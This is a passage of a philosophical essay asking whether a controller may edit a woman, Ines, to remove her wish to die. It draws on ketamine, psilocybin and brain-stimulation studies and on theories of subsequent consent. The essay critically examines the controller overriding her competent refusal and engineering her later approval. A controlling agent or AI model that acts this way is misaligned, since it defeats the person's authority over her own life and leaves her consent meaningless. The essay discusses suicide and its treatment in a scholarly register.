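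For the weary Ines, much depends on how the controller makes things interesting. *Book Review*, an essay about Bostrom's book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two methods. Engineers could enhance people until they appreciated art as far beyond ours as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Or, in a suggestion the essay attributes to Bostrom, people who had run out of art could slightly change their criteria for what counts as interesting. Enhancement would give Ines more to enjoy, as sharper hearing did. Changing her criteria would only make her easier to please, and a controller who repeated the change often enough could leave her as interested in table legs as Peer is.

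### Five edits and three versions of Ines

An edit can change the wish to die itself or something the wish rests on. The following five edits have different effects, but a controller could combine them.

| Edit | What it leaves intact | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain or low mood | her beliefs, her projects and her ability to ask again | circumstances that gave her good reason to be unhappy |
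| Change a belief | her other beliefs and most of her desires | the evidence or argument behind the old belief |
| Add a new categorical desire | the old wish and its grounds | the fact that her own interests had run out |
| Delete only the wish | everything the wish rested on | the fact that nobody has dealt with any of it |
| Remove the capacity to raise the question | possibly her moods and projects | whether she would still want to die if she could consider it |

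If the wish rests on suffering, relieving pain or low mood is the least intrusive of these edits. The ill Ines may still have categorical desires that don't move her while she is depressed. For example, she may love her granddaughter but feel no pull towards seeing her next week. Once the depression lifts, that desire can move her again, and she can still conclude that she wants to die. If the wish outlasts the depression, it is useful to know that it had some other basis.

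A better mood doesn't by itself give the weary Ines anything to live for. It might help her notice something that tunnel vision had made her overlook. Otherwise she becomes Williams's contented immortal, and her cheerfulness hides how little there is in her life. The principled Ines already enjoys herself, so the controller has little to relieve. It could remove her wish to die only by raising her mood so high that she stopped caring about her own judgement.

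Suppose instead that the wish rests on a belief. The ill Ines may be convinced that she will never recover. If she is wrong, the edit makes her belief about her future more accurate, although she will have seen no evidence for the new belief. The weary Ines believes that nothing could interest her again. If she is right and the controller deletes the belief, she will look for something that interests her, find nothing, and come to believe it again.

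The principled Ines believes that a life can be complete and that hers is. Editing this belief would leave her pleasures, her memories and most of her character intact, but it would remove the one belief she would want an opponent to challenge by argument. If she had written down her reasons, she could read them the morning after the edit and find them unconvincing without being able to say what was wrong with them.

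Adding a categorical desire comes closest to supplying what the weary Ines lacks. She might wake, for example, with a passion for mapping underground rivers. She wouldn't have adopted this interest just to have one, as in Gorman's comparison with the airline passenger, so it could motivate her in its own right. But Tanyi and Karlander raise another difficulty by bringing in Williams's later theory of reasons, which holds that people have reason to do only what serves desires they already have, or could reach from those by sound deliberation. Brain surgery, hypnosis and religious conversion don't count as deliberation. Before his conversion, Saul has no reason to go on living for the sake of what Paul will care about. In the same way, on the evening before the edit, the rivers give Ines no reason to go on living, however strongly they move her the next day. The controller could reduce this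 difficulty by choosing a desire that she might have reached by herself, for instance if she had always loved maps, but she would still not know that her own interests had come to an end.

A new passion for rivers would help the other two Ineses less. The ill Ines would still be depressed, so she might feel bound to stay alive for the map while suffering as much as before. The principled Ines never lacked projects, and she would still think that her life should end while also wanting to finish the map. Williams thinks a person's character includes incapacities, things that she cannot bring herself to do. If Ines cannot bring herself to outlive her completed life, the new passion would have to be strong enough to overcome that incapacity.

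Deleting only the wish, which looks like the most modest edit, leaves in place whatever led Ines to want to die, and that may lead her to the same wish again. The principled Ines could quickly reason her way back to it, because she still believes that her life is complete and that a complete life should end. The ill Ines still suffers, but she has lost the wish that might have prompted somebody to ask what was wrong. The weary Ines no longer wants to die, but she has no categorical desire that would make her want to live. She eats when she is hungry and sleeps when she is tired, and instinct may keep her alive for a long time.

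Deletion also doesn't give her what she wanted. According to *Williams on immortality*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, a person can satisfy some desires either by achieving their aim or by extinguishing them. Someone who just wants to stop feeling hungry might be as happy with a pill as with a meal. Categorical desires are different, since a woman who wants to finish a book doesn't get her wish by ceasing to care about it. The principled Ines's wish to die is like the desire to finish the book. The ill Ines's wish may be more like hunger if her real aim is to end the pain, but then the controller should be treating the pain.

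In the original case, the controller must have done more than delete Ines's wish to die, because she said the next morning that she wanted to live, and a person can have no wish to die without wanting to live. A controller who scores outcomes by the wishes she ends with has a reason to go beyond deletion and install a desire to live. Using the earlier numbers, deletion alone gains 5 for her survival, loses 1 for the edit, and gains nothing for satisfying her wish about whether to live, because she no longer has one. The total of 4 is worse than refusal at 5 and release at 10.

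The most drastic edit removes Ines's capacity to ask whether she should go on living. Williams remarks that the question of whether life is desirable is best answered by never being asked. A happy person doesn't ask it because there is so much she wants to do, but the controller can also keep the question from occurring to someone who is neither happy nor busy. The edit would be hard to limit to this one question. Ines might also have to lose the ability to compare her life with other lives or to have a view about its end, and she might no longer understand a friend who was asking the question.

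The ill Ines would probably suffer most from this edit, since she could be in constant distress and never be able to ask whether her life was worth continuing. The weary Ines might drift on for centuries. Any of the other edits would leave both of them able to reconsider and find that they wanted to die after all, which would alert somebody that the edit had failed, but this one would prevent them from reconsidering. The principled Ines might seem perfectly well. She would enjoy her food and her friends as before, and if somebody brought up the old question of whether a life can be complete, she would wait politely for them to change the subject.

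## Medical treatments that already take away a wish to die

Some treatments can make a wish to die fade within weeks, days or even hours, though doctors cannot remove one desire without affecting the rest of the mind. Most of these treatments relieve pain or low mood, which was the least intrusive of the five edits. The patients studied were usually in a crisis or already ill, and most had agreed to treatment, so many were in a very different position from Ines.

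### Ketamine in a suicidal crisis

Antidepressants usually take weeks to work. Ketamine, an anaesthetic, can reduce suicidal thoughts on the day a patient receives it. *Ketamine for the acute treatment of severe suicidal ideation* (Abbar, Demattei and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 156 adults who had voluntarily entered one of seven French hospitals with suicidal thoughts. Each patient received two infusions, one day apart, of either ketamine or a salt-water placebo, in addition to usual care. After three days, 46 of the 73 patients on ketamine (63%) were in full remission, defined as a score of 3 or less on a 38-point scale of suicidal thinking, compared with 25 of the 79 on placebo (32%). Two hours after the first infusion, 44% of the ketamine group and 7% of the placebo group were already in remission.

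Mental pain also fell, from a median score of 8 in both groups to 3.7 with ketamine and 5.0 with placebo by the third day. Hopelessness and depression fell further with ketamine too. Abbar and colleagues suggest that ketamine acts on suicidal thoughts by easing mental pain, but their own test supports this only weakly, because accounting for mental pain barely weakened the link between ketamine and lower suicidal scores. Pain, mood and suicidal thoughts improved together, and the trial doesn't show which of them caused the others to improve.

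The results by diagnosis don't fit very well with the idea that ketamine takes away the wish to die by curing depression. Among patients with bipolar disorder, 85% reached remission on ketamine and 28% on placebo. Among those with a depressive disorder, the figures were 42% and 36%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those with other diagnoses, such as anxiety disorders, they were 62% and 31%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Each group had only about 50 patients, so these percentages are rough.

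By the sixth week, 70% of the ketamine group and 56% of the placebo group were in remission, and the difference was no longer significant because the placebo group had kept improving. Six patients in the ketamine group and eight in the placebo group attempted suicide during the study. One patient in the ketamine group died by suicide, which the oversight committee judged unrelated to the treatment. Ketamine seems to have brought forward a recovery that many of these patients would have reached anyway with ordinary hospital care. That is very valuable in a crisis, but it also means that many of the wishes ketamine removed were not settled, whereas Ines's had already lasted for decades.

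Later reviews also found that ketamine works fast. *A meta-analysis of the effects of ketamine on suicidal ideation* pooled 14 studies with 1,380 participants and found a large effect within the first day, although the estimate was imprecise. A 2025 review of 23 studies, *Anti-Suicidal Effects of Lithium, Ketamine, and Clozapine*, cites two trials in which suicidal thoughts eased within 60 and 90 minutes.

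One problem with many of these trials is that patients may guess they have received ketamine, because it can make people feel dizzy or detached from themselves. *The Ketamine Trial for Acute Suicidality (KETA)* (Strous, Roelandt and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial comparing ketamine with midazolam, a sedative that also has noticeable effects. The researchers plan to recruit 100 suicidal people regardless of diagnosis, because little is known about how ketamine affects suicidality separately from depression.

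The relief can also create a new desire. *Ketamine addiction following a single sub-anaesthetic ketamine treatment for acute suicidality* (Roelandt, Strous and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25-year-old woman whose suicidal thoughts eased for a while after one dose in a pilot study. She then sought ketamine illegally to get the calm back, and within weeks she was using it every day. When she lost access to it, she attempted suicide. The case shows that a treatment can relieve a wish to die and still leave the patient worse off, though a single case is not enough to estimate how common this is.

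### Depression and the desire for death in serious illness

In *Impact of treatment for depression on desire for hastened death* (2010), Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that depression was often a major reason dying patients wanted death to come sooner. They interviewed 372 patients with advanced AIDS soon after admission to a palliative-care facility, and again each month for two months. Patients with a major depressive syndrome received antidepressants and weekly interviews. The desire for hastened death fell dramatically in those who responded to treatment, even though they still had advanced AIDS, and it hardly changed in those whose depression did not improve.

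It is less clear what lifted the depression. Improvement was not significantly associated with taking the medication, although patients with a prescription had the largest falls in the desire for death. Good care, company or time may have contributed.

The same doubt applies to *Successful antidepressant treatment for five terminally ill cancer patients*. It describes six depressed patients, three of whom had asked for sedation until death. A week after they started antidepressants, five of the six felt much better and no longer had suicidal thoughts or asked for sedation. That is faster than antidepressants usually work, and the report has no comparison group.

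Psilocybin, the hallucinogen in some mushrooms, may reduce fear of death as well as improve mood. Griffiths, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Psilocybin produces substantial and sustained decreases in depression and anxiety*, gave 51 patients with life-threatening cancer a high dose in one session and a very low dose in another, five weeks apart and in either order. The patients also had several meetings with trained monitors. The high-dose session improved their mood and quality of life and reduced their anxiety and fear of death.

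Another 2016 cancer trial, *Rapid and sustained symptom reduction following psilocybin treatment for anxiety and depression*, reports less hopelessness and demoralization, a measure that covers loss of meaning and desire for hastened death. Six and a half months later, the patients' attitudes to death had also improved. So a person can become more at ease with dying and less eager to hasten it.

Psilocybin's effect on suicidal thoughts themselves looks modest. *Psychedelics and Suicide-Related Outcomes* summarises a later analysis of the same trial, in which suicidal thoughts fell over the six and a half months but did not differ significantly between the psilocybin and placebo groups. A 2025 meta-analysis of psychiatric trials, *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths*, found nine studies with 593 participants and could pool seven of them. Psilocybin reduced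 suicidal thoughts by 0.24 standard deviations more than the control treatments did, a small effect.

The more dramatic figures come from studies without a control group. *The Emergence of Psilocybin in Psychiatry and Neuroscience* cites a trial in which 30 patients with both cancer and depression received group therapy with one dose of psilocybin. After eight weeks, 80% of them still showed a good response.

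Many patients in the 2016 trial called their psilocybin experience highly meaningful. If a drug makes life seem meaningful, it has changed something close to a belief, and it is hard to say whether the patient has learned something or only feels that things are significant. These patients could at least talk the experience over with a therapist afterwards and decide what to make of it.

### Wishes that outlast the depression

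Doctors can use fast-acting treatments to relieve a patient's depression and then ask again whether the patient wants to die. *Rapid-Response Treatments for Depression and Requests for Physician-Assisted Death* (Berens and Kim, 2022) discusses three terminally ill patients with depression who had requested an assisted death and then took ketamine in a trial run by Rosenblat and Li.

- A 60-year-old woman with ovarian cancer withdrew her request once the depression had gone. Looking back, she thought that guilt and a distorted sense of being a burden had largely driven it.
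- A 67-year-old woman with pancreatic cancer had felt guilty about leaving her family and could not settle on a date. As her depression improved, the guilt and indecision went away, and she became surer that she wanted an assisted death. She died naturally before the date came.
- An 80-year-old man with prostate cancer improved so much that his wife said he was "back to himself". He began receiving friends in his hospital room and told his sister what he had decided. The decision itself never changed, and he had an assisted death three days after his last dose.

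Berens and Kim argue that treatment of this kind makes it easier to judge whether depression is behind a request, and that it can improve a patient's last weeks whatever the patient decides. It helps with that judgment only because it treats mood without directly removing the wish to die. Ketamine lifted the mood of all three patients but left each of them able to go on wanting to die, so when one of them stopped, that suggested depression had been behind the request. If doctors had deleted the wish directly, all three requests would have vanished and nobody would have learned which of them came from depression. A more precise edit would be more certain to work on Ines, but the controller would learn less from her new wish to live about whether the old wish had been a symptom.

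Some patients will refuse the treatment. Berens and Kim point out that a doctor may then have to accept the refusal of a low-risk treatment and help the patient die, which is irreversible and which the treatment might have made unnecessary. In the Netherlands, the doctor and patient must agree that no reasonable alternative exists, so the doctor can decline to help. Canadian law requires that the suffering cannot be relieved under conditions the patient considers acceptable, so the patient's refusal can be enough to meet this requirement, even though depression may have influenced the refusal.

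Two patients who kept their request are too few to show how often a wish to die persists after depression is successfully treated. There is more evidence on how many people who want to die are not depressed. *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying* examined 58 people, most of them with cancer, who had asked a doctor for aid in dying or had contacted an organisation that helps people obtain it. Of these, 43 did not meet the criteria for depression. Most of the participants came through that organisation, and only about a quarter of the clients it notified took part, so the true proportion could be different.

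The Dutch surveys of older people are harder to use for this purpose because they select people who are not severely ill but may still be depressed. The size of the group also depends on how it is defined. In *Current wishes to die*, 62 of 1,563 middle-aged and older adults had a current wish to die or a weak wish to live, but only 11 had a moderate or strong wish to die in the past week.

About a fifth of the older people with a persistent death wish and no severe illness say that they have had it all their lives, according to *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness*. When the wife of the man with prostate cancer said that he was back to himself, she was comparing him with how he had been before he wished to die. Someone who has always wished to die has no earlier self without the wish, so a doctor who removed it could not describe this as restoring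 the person. Removing it might still be good, for instance if a lifelong depression caused the wish.

### Electrodes for severe depression

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to part of the brain. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano first tried it for depression in 2003, on a former nurse whom no other treatment had helped. They aimed at a small region called area 25, which Mayberg believed was overactive in depression. The science writer Lone Frank tells the story in *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* (Nautilus). When the current reached the right spot, the patient felt a sudden calm, which she compared to finding the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The calm vanished when they switched the current off. Patients who improved for good did so gradually, over months.

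In an early study by Lozano's group (2008), summarised in *A Decade of Progress in Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subcallosal Cingulate*, 12 of 20 patients had responded after six months and 11 after a year. Blinded trials, in which patients don't know whether the current is on, gave less consistent results. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, a 2026 review, reports that 10 of 25 patients improved significantly in one trial, but that researchers stopped two larger trials early because real stimulation did no better than the control condition. In *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018) blame enthusiasm for an immature technology and think the failed trials did not aim the stimulation well enough at each patient's brain.

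Newer "closed-loop" devices record brain activity and stimulate only when they detect a pattern linked to the patient's symptoms. *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes how doctors set one up in a trial at the University of California, San Francisco. They first implant ten temporary electrodes and spend ten days looking for the best place to stimulate and for a pattern that the device could detect. They then replace the electrodes with a permanent device and fit its detector to that patient. The approach is still at a very early stage. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found five studies from 2021 to 2024. None had more than five patients, and only one study concerned depression.

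A closed-loop device can act before the patient has reported, or perhaps even noticed, that anything is wrong. A patient who asked for the device might be very glad of this. But a controller with a much better device could interrupt Ines's wish to die each time it began to form, and she might never hold it long enough to make a request. No such device exists. Today's devices respond to signs of a broad state such as low mood, and the depression trials mainly measured how severe the depression was, so they provide little evidence about what happened to any wish to die.

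### Turning up the current for happiness

A stimulator that can lift someone's mood to normal may be able to lift it further. Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German man who had electrodes in his brain's reward system to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. After a battery change, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At one volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts, his happiness was 10 and he had no anxiety. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on three volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales.

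The next day he asked to go home a "little happier". Synofzik refused, and later argued with two colleagues that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels because a patient wants it. They compared this to pacemakers, which patients don't set themselves. Frank objects that everyone is an expert on their own mood, while most people know little about heart rhythms. Synofzik and his colleagues thought there was too little evidence that extra happiness would do the man good, given the cost of the treatment, though they did not consider it necessarily unethical.

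Doctors who treat depression this way also disagree about what they are treating. Mayberg sees depression as an active mental pain. She says removing it brings patients from minus 10 up to zero, and what they do from there is their own responsibility. One of her patients, who once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated, until Mayberg explained that nothing more was coming. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer thinks the central symptom is an inability to feel pleasure. He stimulates part of the reward system because he thinks people need desire and enjoyment to work towards anything. He says he has never seen this make a patient hypomanic (mildly manic).

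The dispute matters for the weary Ines. Mayberg doubts that calming area 25 would help someone who has no mental pain but doesn't find life good enough. If she is right, the treatment might rescue the ill Ines but not the weary one. Schläpfer's approach might help the weary Ines enjoy things, but she would still need something to live for. In a case from 1986, a woman with an electrode for chronic pain found that stimulating herself felt wonderful, and she spent whole days doing it and lost interest in her husband and children.

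### The patient whose competence depended on a setting

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues, describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease. He had no wish to die, but his doctors faced a problem that any controller would face. He had been receiving deep brain stimulation for three years, which helped him to move but had also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts, and his doctors considered him incompetent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help.

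When the doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They could not find a setting in between. He could live in a nursing home, mentally clear but barely able to move, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

The doctors could have asked him with the stimulation on or off, and they had to decide which answer would count. After a long ethical evaluation, they asked him with it off, because he was then competent to decide about his treatment. He chose the stimulation and the mania, and they had him legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward, as he wished.

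The man knew both conditions from experience, and he agreed beforehand, while his judgement was good, to what the doctors then did. His choice to lose that judgement may seem odd, but if he was entitled to make the final decision about his own treatment, he was entitled to choose this.

The doctors' rule of asking the patient when he is competent would also help with the ill Ines. If depression has damaged her ability to decide, the controller could treat it first and ask her afterwards. The rule doesn't help with the principled Ines, who is equally competent on the evening before the edit and the next morning, but gives opposite answers. A controller that may choose when to ask her can get whichever answer it prefers. The doctors avoided this problem only because the stimulation was crude enough to damage the man's judgement as well as change his mood.

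Crude changes are also easier for other people to notice. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two other Parkinson's patients who became hypomanic under stimulation. Neither was aware of it or complained of side effects. Their families reported the change in behaviour, and new stimulation settings ended the hypomania. After a precise edit, Ines's family might notice no change except that she no longer wanted to die.

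Even if someone did notice, Ines could not undo the edit herself. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out that a patient can stop taking a drug or ignore a therapist's advice at any time, but depends largely on the doctor for the settings of a stimulator. They conclude that doctors have to communicate more carefully, and must follow a competent patient's decision even when they would advise against it.

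The man's doctors could also turn the stimulation down and ask him again. If the edit to Ines were reversible, the controller could likewise suspend it, perhaps for a week each year, and ask her whether she wanted it back. That would be fairer than asking her only while the edit was active, provided the controller would accept a no. She might well dread that week, because she would expect to spend it wanting to die.

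## Whether agreement given after the edit counts as consent

Suppose the controller tells Ines about the edit but never suspends it. She thinks it over and says she is glad, and the controller records her answer as consent. Subsequent consent is approval given only after someone else has acted. It has serious defenders, who mostly had in mind cases where people already accept some interference, such as raising children or treating severe mental illness.

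### Approval that comes later

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin asks when it is acceptable to restrict people's freedom for their own good. He thinks parents may do this because children can't yet make fully rational decisions. But the parents are betting that the child will eventually see that they were right. Dworkin calls this "future-oriented consent" because it concerns what the child will come to welcome.

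Dworkin doesn't extend this idea to adults, for whom he looks to agreement given in advance. Odysseus's sailors may ignore his orders to untie him because he told them beforehand to do so. Where nobody has given such instructions, Dworkin considers what restrictions fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own worst decisions. He thinks they would accept an enforced waiting period before suicide, since fear and depression can pass and death is irreversible, but sees no reason for them to accept an absolute ban. He also imagines a board that would have to talk with the person, though the person wouldn't need its approval. The principled Ines has waited for decades and talked with everyone who wanted to talk, so under Dworkin's scheme the controller would have no ground left for refusing her, let alone for editing her.

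*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) bases a general defence of paternalism on consent. Coercing people for their own good seems to violate their right not to be interfered with, and Carter thinks their actual consent can answer that charge. Van De Veer (1979) quotes her conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. The person may consent explicitly, before or after the interference. It can also be enough that afterwards they are disposed to consent if someone asks them or gives them a relevant piece of information. On their own, these conditions are easy for the controller to meet, because the edited Ines is disposed to consent before anyone has spoken to her.

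The psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed the "thank you" theory of involuntary commitment in a 1975 monograph. Robitscher's review quotes Stone's test, which is whether a reasonable person with the patient's illness would give up some freedom, in that particular institution, for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also requires a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, an incompetent refusal, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. Despite the theory's name, the patient doesn't have to say thank you. The test is what a reasonable person would accept, so it relies on hypothetical consent, which Enoch thinks can never meet the concern for sovereignty. That failure may not matter much if depression has made the ill Ines incompetent to decide. The theory does not cover the principled Ines, because she has no illness and her refusal is competent.

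### An edit that produces its own approval

If later approval were enough to justify an intervention, anyone who could produce the approval could justify the intervention. *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) discusses John Rawls's version of this objection. In his example, a psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards the patient will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thinks this endorsement is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. The psychiatrist would be justifying the treatment by the patient's later approval, which the treatment itself will have caused.

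Howard also retells a supposedly true story about an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a boy to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Few people would conclude that the father had done nothing wrong.

The fact that an edit caused the person's later approval isn't enough to discredit that approval. Piano lessons also help produce the adult who is grateful for them. Defenders of subsequent consent therefore need to explain which causes invalidate an approval and which don't.

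In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) replies that we already need some rule for deciding which opinion counts when people change their minds, and that any adequate rule would favour the opinion a person held before being brainwashed. Chwang mentions Joel Feinberg's proposal that we follow the most voluntary decision and, in a tie, perhaps the earlier one. The Dutch doctors' rule, which is to ask patients when they are competent, couldn't decide between the principled Ines's two answers, but Feinberg's would favour the earlier one.

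Some people, such as children who grow up in a cult, never had an earlier opinion. For them, Chwang looks at how the approval came about. Brainwashing produces consent by bypassing the person's rational processes. Holding a pedestrian back from an unsafe bridge leaves those processes intact, so he can use them to decide whether he minds. Chwang admits that this does not settle exactly which causes are acceptable.

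Ketamine also works without persuading the patient. If every change that bypassed a person's reasoning invalidated their later approval, a recovered patient's thanks would count for nothing too. Chwang's test would be more plausible if applied to the approval itself, not to every change that preceded it. The three patients Berens and Kim discuss could still reconsider their requests after taking ketamine, whereas an edit that predetermines Ines's conclusion leaves her nothing to reconsider.

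An edit that gives her a passion for mapping underground rivers is harder to classify. When she says she is glad, she can point to the half-finished map. Howard thinks this sort of answer deserves some weight. All our values have causes, and people can have good reasons for endorsing values that someone else caused them to have. (Whether a desire that someone else installed is really her own is another matter.)

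Howard's own solution is to compare what the person would think under each option. A prediction that someone will reasonably be glad of an act supports the act only if we can also reasonably expect that they would have regretted its omission. The principled Ines will be glad of the controller's choice whether it edits her or leaves her as she is, so her future attitudes justify neither option, and the controller has to find other grounds. But if the ill Ines went untreated and eventually recovered by herself, she might well wish that somebody had treated her years earlier. In that case she would approve of treatment whether or not she had received it.

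Howard writes about parents, who already have authority to decide for a small child. The controller would have to show that it has such authority over Ines, and nothing she says after the edit can establish that.

### Permission has to come first

Consent can give permission for an act, and it can also be evidence that the act was good for the person. These functions have different requirements, and the idea that agreement after the edit counts as consent gets much of its plausibility from confusing them.

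Permission changes what another person may do, so it has to exist when they do it. Van De Veer holds that people keep a right until they give it up, and found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove an earlier right. Chwang replies that a bank can properly lend money today because of a future repayment. But the borrower asked for the loan and promised to repay it before the bank handed over the money. If the bank had taken somebody's savings, expecting them to approve later, it would have had no permission.

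Chwang also thinks subsequent consent explains why, in John Stuart Mill's example, a passer-by may seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives the simpler explanation that the man doesn't know about the danger and there is no time to warn him. His ignorance would justify seizing him even if he stayed angry about it for the rest of his life.

Chwang's most useful point is that consent and gratitude are different. A prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. The owner can be glad about how things turned out and still demand compensation for the bag. For Chwang, consenting to an act means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation and any right to press charges. So even for Chwang, the main defender of subsequent consent, Ines hasn't yet consented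 to anything when she says at breakfast that she is glad.

Suppose Ines goes further and says that she doesn't mind and won't complain. She can give up a complaint only if she has one. If she had agreed the evening before the edit, no complaint would have arisen, but by the next morning she is cancelling one that already exists. Chwang suggests that subsequent consent might be a kind of forgiveness. That seems about right, but forgiveness presupposes a wrong. Even if Ines released the controller from any duty to make amends, it would still have acted without her permission. The release itself is doubtful if the edit caused her to give it.

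Chwang treats sex as a special case, in which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given earlier or later. It is hard to see why sex should be the only case, since whether someone else may alter Ines's mind and whether she goes on living are at least as intimate. If she had said the evening before that nobody was to change her, Chwang's exception would probably protect her.

### What her approval is evidence of

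Later approval could still be evidence of how much weight the earlier refusal deserved. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that when enough patients come to approve of coercive treatment, this may show that doctors were right "not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal". On this view, the approval still doesn't cancel the refusal.

Bayes's rule gives a way to measure how much an approval tells us. Let G mean that the intervention was good for the person, and A that she later approves. Then

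P(G | A) = P(A | G) × P(G) ÷ [P(A | G) × P(G) + P(A | not G) × P(not G)].

Suppose P(G) starts at 0.5. If an edit produces approval in every case, good or bad, then P(G | A) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the approval leaves the probability unchanged. If instead a treatment is followed by approval in 80% of good cases and 20% of bad ones, then P(G | A) = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

The table adds two other cases, again with invented numbers and even starting odds.

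| Intervention | Approval if good | Approval if bad | Chance it was good, if she approves | Chance it was good, if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that always produces approval | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | never arises |
| Treatment that leaves her free to judge | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Edit that occasionally fails | 99% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Treatment after which she answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

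A person's approval is evidence that the intervention was good for her only if she would have been less likely to approve had it been bad for her. Being able to withhold approval isn't enough, because someone answering at random can do that too, and we learn nothing from her answer. The third intervention's occasional failures matter because, although approval after it is nearly worthless as evidence, a complaint is strong evidence that something went wrong. A controller with a record of almost universal satisfaction should therefore look hardest at the few people who object.

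None of this counts against the edit. If the controller had good independent reasons to put the chance of benefit at 0.9, Ines's guaranteed approval would not change that estimate. The controller could not, however, cite her approval as a further reason.

### Patients who changed their minds

Real patients sometimes withhold approval. For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner and colleagues interviewed 433 people within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. About a third of the admissions were involuntary. They interviewed 267 of the patients again some weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had said they needed hospital, only 9 (5%) changed their minds.

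One possible explanation is that people who feel better give kinder answers about everything. Gardner and colleagues checked this and found that the patients' other judgements had barely changed. The patients reported as much coercion as before, thought their admission no fairer, and felt no better about it. Because they revised one belief but kept their complaints, it is more likely that they had thought about the answer. The controller couldn't make this comparison after an edit that made Ines approve of everything.

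The numbers can't be put directly into Bayes's rule, because nobody knows which of the admissions were good for the patients. They also aren't enough to justify commitment, since 61% of the involuntarily committed patients who had denied needing hospital still denied it at follow-up. Of the patients who had denied needing hospital, 44% of those who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who didn't feel coerced.

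Gardner and colleagues think "thank you" is a misleading name for what they found, because coerced patients showed little sign of gratitude, even when they had concluded that they needed the treatment. A person can believe that treatment helped them and still resent the people who forced it on them.

Dax Cowart is the best-known example. In 1973, when he was 25, a propane explosion killed his father and left him blind and severely burned. For more than a year he asked doctors to stop his extremely painful treatment and let him die, but they kept treating him. He later became a successful lawyer and married. Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent* reports that he described his life as better than most people's, but still wished the doctors had let him die instead of making him endure the treatment, and said they had no right to override him.

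In *Confronting Death* (Cowart and Burt 1998), the legal scholar Robert Burt disagrees with Cowart about what respect for autonomy requires. Burt thinks a doctor should do more than ask what the patient wants before acting on a refusal like Cowart's. His view is a reason to keep talking to Ines, which the overnight edit makes impossible.

Cowart's doctors changed his body and his prospects but left him able to judge what they had done. Ines could be in a similar position if the controller removed her wish to die and left her other opinions alone. She might say that she wants to live, enjoys living, and thinks the controller had no right to do this to her. A controller that also wanted her approval would have to edit her opinion of the edit, and it would have even less reason to believe her when she said she approved.

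### Whether future gladness is a reason to act

Before the edit, the controller might instead reason, "Ines will be glad I did it, so I should do it." *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines the first-person version of this argument. One evening Harman could work on a paper or go to a film. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should, which looks like good reasoning.

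Suppose a fourteen-year-old is thinking about having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad the child exists. Harman thinks she should still wait. Her later gladness would be neither unreasonable nor misinformed, unlike the delusion she would have if she took a drug that made her happy about terrible choices.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth. Reasonable preferences can change with whom we love and who we have become. The girl doesn't yet love the child, so she can't yet have the reason that will later make her gladness reasonable.

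Future gladness is good evidence that you should do something when the same fact explains both why you should do it and why you will be glad you did. For example, Harman should work on the paper because it will go better if she does, and she will be glad for the same reason. Harman lists several things that can defeat this evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading information. It may also come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have been.

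The edited Ines may love her rivers and the friends she has made while mapping them, and she may be entirely reasonable in preferring a world in which the controller edited her. But she had none of these attachments the evening before the edit, so her later preference doesn't support the decision to create them. This is a better objection to the controller than the comparison with brainwashing, because it doesn't require us to think she is confused.

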